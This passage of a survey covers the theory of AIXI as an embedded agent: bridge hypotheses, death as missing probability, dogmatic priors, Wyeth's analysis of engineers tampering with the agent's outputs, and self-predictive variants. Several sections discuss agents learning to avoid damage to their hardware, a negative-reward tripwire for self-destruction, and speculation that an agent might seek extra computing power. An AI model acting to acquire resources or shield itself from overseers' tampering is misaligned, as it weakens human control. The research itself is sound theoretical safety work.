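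Two hypotheses fit Cai's data. In one, black tiles always look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta, but the laws of the grid are complicated. In the other, the only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The first hypothesis has a simpler bridge but more complicated physics than the second, and they make different predictions about the colours Cai will see.

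An agent therefore has to weigh the complexity of its bridge against the complexity of its model of the world. If it penalizes complicated bridges too little, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some experience. If it penalizes them too much, Cai will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its sensations. AIXI avoids the choice because it has one bridge it can never revise, under which it experiences a 3 exactly when the environment program prints a 3.

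An agent that could revise its bridge hypotheses could learn that its thoughts depend on a particular processor. It could then infer from damage to similar machines what an anvil would do to its own. But Bensinger had no formula for assigning probabilities to bridge hypotheses. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a later post in the series, calls such hypotheses "extremely awkward" and warns that rules suited to one brain might fail once the agent expands onto new hardware.

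The wider research problem is naturalized induction, which Bensinger defines in *Naturalized Induction* as the search for a reasoning method that treats the reasoner, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world. The subproblems he lists include formalizing the anvil problem and finding reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses.

### Soares's two problems

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) tried to state what a solution would have to achieve. He began with induction, or learning to predict the world. Solomonoff's version of this problem specifies which environments the agent might face (all computable ones), how to score its predictions (by the logarithm of the probability it gave each observed bit) and how to weight the environments (by simplicity). Soares wanted to specify the same three things for an agent inside its environment, and found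 each difficult.

Most computable environments do not contain the agent, so it would be odd to test the agent on them. But nobody had defined what it means for an environment to contain a given algorithm. It is also unclear how to score an embedded agent, because it can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. And a preference for simplicity requires a list of possible realities to apply it to, which must be broad enough to accommodate unexpected discoveries in physics.

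Another obstacle is that any predictor that limits the running time of its hypotheses, as AIXItl does, exceeds that limit itself. Simulating a world that contains the predictor would also exceed the limit, so the predictor assigns its own existence a probability of zero. Soares concluded that embedded agents need a theory of reasoning about things they cannot compute, which did not yet exist.

His second problem is interaction, or learning to achieve goals in the world. He illustrated it with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but finding X requires reversing a hash, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The reward is 1 for P and 10 for X if the agent stays cool, and 0 if it overheats.

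Two agents might both choose P, one immediately and the other after an hour of trying to find X. The first gets a reward of 1, but the second overheats and gets 0. An environment program in Hutter's framework receives only the action, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot give them different rewards. No environment in AIXI's hypothesis class therefore represents this game for all agents. The anvil case was different because the damage followed from an action, which the program does receive.

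A reader suggested adding a heat sensor so that the agent could learn which actions go with high temperatures. So8res (2015) replied that some agents might then succeed, but that AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it cannot consider computing less for a few steps. In any case, he said, the problem was that no measure of intelligence took the agent's hardware into account.

Soares had given a cleaner example in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*. A robot can exchange cargo worth $1 for cargo worth $100, but only if it first rewrites part of its own program so that its trading partner can check that it will keep its word. AIXItl controls no part of its memory except its output, so it can never make the trade, however long it trains. Connecting its output to its program would remove the obstacle, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, and Hutter's guarantees would not apply to it. AIXItl's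 failure here follows from its design and does not depend on any guess about program lengths.

The 2015 report leaves both problems open. Judging an embedded agent by what it could have done requires saying what would happen if a deterministic machine produced an output that it does not produce, and Soares had no satisfactory account of this. He also described the problem of ontology identification, which Hibbard's plant-tending agent faces too. Even if the goal is only to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, the agent's model may be based on physics in which atoms are not fundamental. In late 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a formal approach to naturalized induction called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained in a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP.

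## What has been proved about death, tampering and embedded versions of AIXI, 2016 to 2026

One of the specialists in the 2014 dispute interpreted a stop in AIXI's percepts as death and wanted a proof of what AIXI would come to believe about it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) contains several such proofs.

### Death as missing probability

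AIXI's predictions can sum to less than 1 because some of its programs stop printing, and no algorithm can identify all of these in advance. Suppose that after some action AIXI assigns a probability of 0.6 to seeing the laboratory and 0.3 to seeing darkness. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death. This interpretation fits the formalism, which defines an agent as a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no new input and the agent never acts again.

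They also proved that, for choosing actions, death in this sense is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever, much as another specialist had argued in 2014. AIXI can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it.

But the value of death is then fixed at 0, whatever the other rewards are. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every option loses the same amount, but here it can reverse them. In the example with 100 steps left and a reward of 0.5 per step, staying alive is worth 50 and immediate death is worth 0. After the subtraction, staying alive is worth −50 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers death.

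Martin and colleagues proved two results about AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided that some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

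Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later questioned whether missing probability means death. They knew of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance of dying. A program that stops printing may just have failed as a predictor. They proposed treating the missing probability as total ignorance of what comes next, and examined a rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

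If the lowest possible reward is 0, this rule gives the same values as the death interpretation. Otherwise their values can differ, as in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment. Action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t).

| Policy | Value if missing percepts mean death | Value if the agent assumes the worst |
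|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The lowest reward here is 1, so the pessimistic agent expects at least 1 per step after the interaction ends, and it takes the risk. When rewards lie between −1 and 0, the pessimistic agent is the more careful of the two, because it expects −1 at every step after the interaction ends and so has no reason to try to bring about its end.

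### Why survival makes AIXI bolder

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn what an anvil does. Suppose every step in its world carries a 10% risk of death, and its hypothesis class also contains a safe world that is otherwise identical. Surviving a step has a probability of 0.9 in the risky world and 1 in the safe one, so each survived step multiplies the odds of "risky" against "safe" by 0.9. After 20 survived steps, the factor is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If AIXI started with even odds, it now gives the risky world a probability of 11%, but its real chance of surviving another 20 steps is still 12%.

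Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the risky world, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that in any computable risky world, as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the history it experiences. An AIXI that has survived many small dangers will therefore tend to underestimate the next one of the same kind.

This applies only to risks that AIXI actually takes. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff to certain death. An AIXI that expects the jump to be fatal never jumps. It would observe the same things if the cliff were harmless, so the odds it gives to a deadly cliff over a harmless one stay the same however long it lives.

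The same applies to an anvil that AIXI leaves alone. Years of ordinary work would not change the relative odds of jackpot and ruin in the 100-step example, unless AIXI saw something relevant, such as an anvil crushing another machine. An AIXI that initially assigns a high enough probability to ruin can keep that estimate indefinitely, but if the initial probability is too low, the experience that would correct it may destroy AIXI.

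### How much depends on the prior

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice matters little for predicting a fixed sequence, since a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015).

Leike and Hutter showed in the same paper that AIXI's actions have no such protection. A suitable choice of machine produces their dogmatic prior, under which AIXI believes it is likely to get zero reward if it departs from a chosen policy. AIXI therefore follows the policy and never discovers that this belief is false. This works for any computable policy, as long as AIXI expects at least a small, fixed amount of reward from following it.

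The chosen policy could be to drop an anvil immediately. Suppose AIXI is 90% sure that dropping the anvil leads to ruin and otherwise expects business as usual. In the 100-step example, dropping it has an expected reward of 0.1 × 49.5 = 4.95. If the prior also makes AIXI 95% sure that leaving the anvil alone brings zero reward forever, leaving it alone has an expected reward of only 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, so AIXI drops it. Such a machine is contrived, but it satisfies the definition. So neither Yudkowsky's prediction nor its denial holds for every version of AIXI.

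### Tampering with the agent's actions

On 29 August 2024 Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, pointed out an ambiguity in AIXI's definition. The definition specifies what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could have produced, but not what it does off-policy, when the history contains an action that AIXI would not have chosen. Such a history could arise if engineers put an electrode into the computer and changed its output.

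The usual extension accepts the recorded actions and chooses the best next one. Wyeth compared this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. An AIXI extended this way learns nothing about its own vulnerability from the electrode, because it treats the altered actions as somebody's bad choices.

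In Wyeth's alternative, AIXI ignores the recorded actions and recalculates what it would have done, using only its percepts. It works out its first action, uses that and the first percept to work out the second, and continues to the present:

a*ₜ = AIXI's choice after the history a*₁ e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the percept at step t, and a*ₜ is the action AIXI would have chosen. Suppose the electrode turns "raise the arm" into "lower the arm". Under the usual extension, AIXI's record contains "lower" and the camera shows the arm going down, so the two match. Under the alternative, AIXI calculates that it chose "raise" but sees the arm go down. It can then look for a pattern in when this happens.

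Wyeth proved a theorem about this second agent. Let f be a rule that gives the probability of each actual action, given what the agent intended and what has happened so far. Suppose a larger environment receives the intended actions, applies f to them and passes the results to the original environment. When f corrupts its actions, the recalculating agent receives each possible sequence of percepts with the same probability as an undisturbed AIXI in the larger environment, so its expected reward is also the same.

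If f is computable, the larger environment belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI can learn about the tampering as it learns about anything else. The theorem does not guarantee that it learns in time, because the larger environment may contain a choice like the one in HeavenHell, where a single wrong guess loses the agent all future reward.

Wyeth's argument about the anvil builds on this theorem. Before giving the agent powerful limbs, engineers teach it about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware. The agent watches its own actions through a camera during the tampering. The simplest explanation of the disturbances should be that ordinary physics affects a particular processor, which affects what the agent's body does. Under the same physics, an anvil falling on that processor would disturb every later action and might leave the agent with zero reward forever. The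 agent would therefore leave the anvil alone, although it still could not believe that the processor produces its choices.

The step from harmless tampering to fear of the anvil remains informal. It depends on the physical explanation being short enough to outweigh its rivals, and neither Wyeth, Bensinger nor Bensinger's critics calculated the program lengths. It also assumes that the engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI. A real approximation would improve with more computing time, so it might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for tampering. Wyeth suspected that it might then seek more computing power to reduce the apparent corruption, but could not prove it.

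Wyeth also reported that Hutter had always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, reasoning that people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. Readers objected that people also feel pain. One pointed out that people who cannot feel pain injure themselves badly. Some go blind from poking themselves in the eye to see how others react, some jump off roofs to impress their friends, and some walk on an injured foot until it needs amputating.

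This is a good objection to Hutter's analogy, since it suggests that pain explains much of what he attributed to human reasoning. Wyeth agreed that a pain signal would be wise. Sensors could lower the reward when something threatens the robot's body, and AIXI would learn to avoid that signal long before it understood what the signal meant. He still thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the lesson from harmless tampering, perhaps with a few further modifications.

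### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, introduces the wider problem with Alexei, an imaginary video-game player. Alexei can hold every possible game in his mind, but he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game affects the brain he plays it with. The survey describes the problems faced by agents whose environment can affect the way they think, and other researchers have tried to adapt AIXI to handle these difficulties.

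Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor introduced reflective AIXI in 2015. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will print, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle what the program itself will print and then print the opposite, so any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such questions at random.

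With this device, an environment can contain an exact copy of the agent, which was impossible for the original AIXI. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They note that a program can approximate a suitable oracle, and hence the agent, by making guesses that eventually stop changing. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would reason about improving its own hardware.

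*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that plans differently. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every future step, while Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions. It has one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it estimates how much reward would follow each available action if it then acted as it expects to, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

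Self-AIXI can therefore foresee that it will act badly after an accident, much like Orseau and Ring's agents with modifiable code. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that Self-AIXI assumes agent and environment are independent. If it saw an anvil crush ten other computers, it would learn something about the world, but it would not change the weights of its hypotheses about its own policy, because those change only with its own actions.

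Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, note that the original proof that Self-AIXI eventually behaves optimally relies on unjustified assumptions, and they prove a version without them. Their Self-AIXI chooses a random action with a small probability τ at every step. It ends up close to optimal if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own true policy. Reflective oracles can satisfy this condition.

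The random actions are a problem if one of them is to drop the anvil. Suppose τ is 1% and the agent always has ten actions to choose from. Then it has a 0.1% chance of dropping the anvil at random on each step, and a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps. This does not contradict the theorem, which compares the agent's expected future reward with the best still available. Once the anvil has reduced every possible future reward to zero, the agent is trivially optimal.

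Kim and Lee also introduced AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each action without modelling its environment. Tampering can mislead it in a different way, because if somebody else has been choosing its actions, AIQI learns how much reward each action leads to when that person remains in control. Kim and Lee proved that it can then fail to approach the best behaviour even in cases where AIXI would succeed.

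Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct modification, joint AIXI, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts all of it with a universal distribution. A hypothesis must therefore explain the agent's actions as well as the world's responses, so each action is evidence about which hypothesis is true. The agent chooses an action by comparing the percepts that the distribution predicts after each option.

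Joint AIXI can fail in a simple environment where each percept is a copy of the last action. A history might run 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with actions and percepts alternating. AIXI receives the actions as inputs, so the program "copy the action" always predicts correctly and never loses weight relative to other programs. Joint AIXI predicts the actions as well as the percepts, so a hypothesis with the copying rule can lose weight to one that predicts the actions better but gets the percepts wrong. Wyeth and Hutter showed that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident in the copying rule.

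Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they sum to 1 solves this problem. Joint AIXI then learns to predict the percepts of any computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. The rescaling also removes the probability shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death, though the agent could still represent death as an endless run of zero rewards.

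The failure may never occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter assumed that an adversary picks the actions, because joint AIXI's own choices come from a process outside its hypothesis class. But the agent picks its own actions, and it may never produce the sequences that cause the failure. It is therefore unknown whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) also applies a universal distribution to whole histories, but its agent updates its beliefs only on the world's responses, not on its own actions.

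*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents consider whole "universes", each containing the agent and its environment. Unlike Self-AIXI, such an agent can use evidence about the world to predict itself, and vice versa. For instance, in a game against an exact copy of itself, it can infer from its own decision to cooperate that the copy will cooperate too.

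According to *From AGI to ASI*, this framework addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself part of its environment. In principle, an agent also needs this link between self and world to learn from the destruction of similar machines that its own is vulnerable. But the paper's central results concern how agents predict one another and when they cooperate. Such an agent would still need a prior that gives enough weight to universes in which the anvil ends its rewards.
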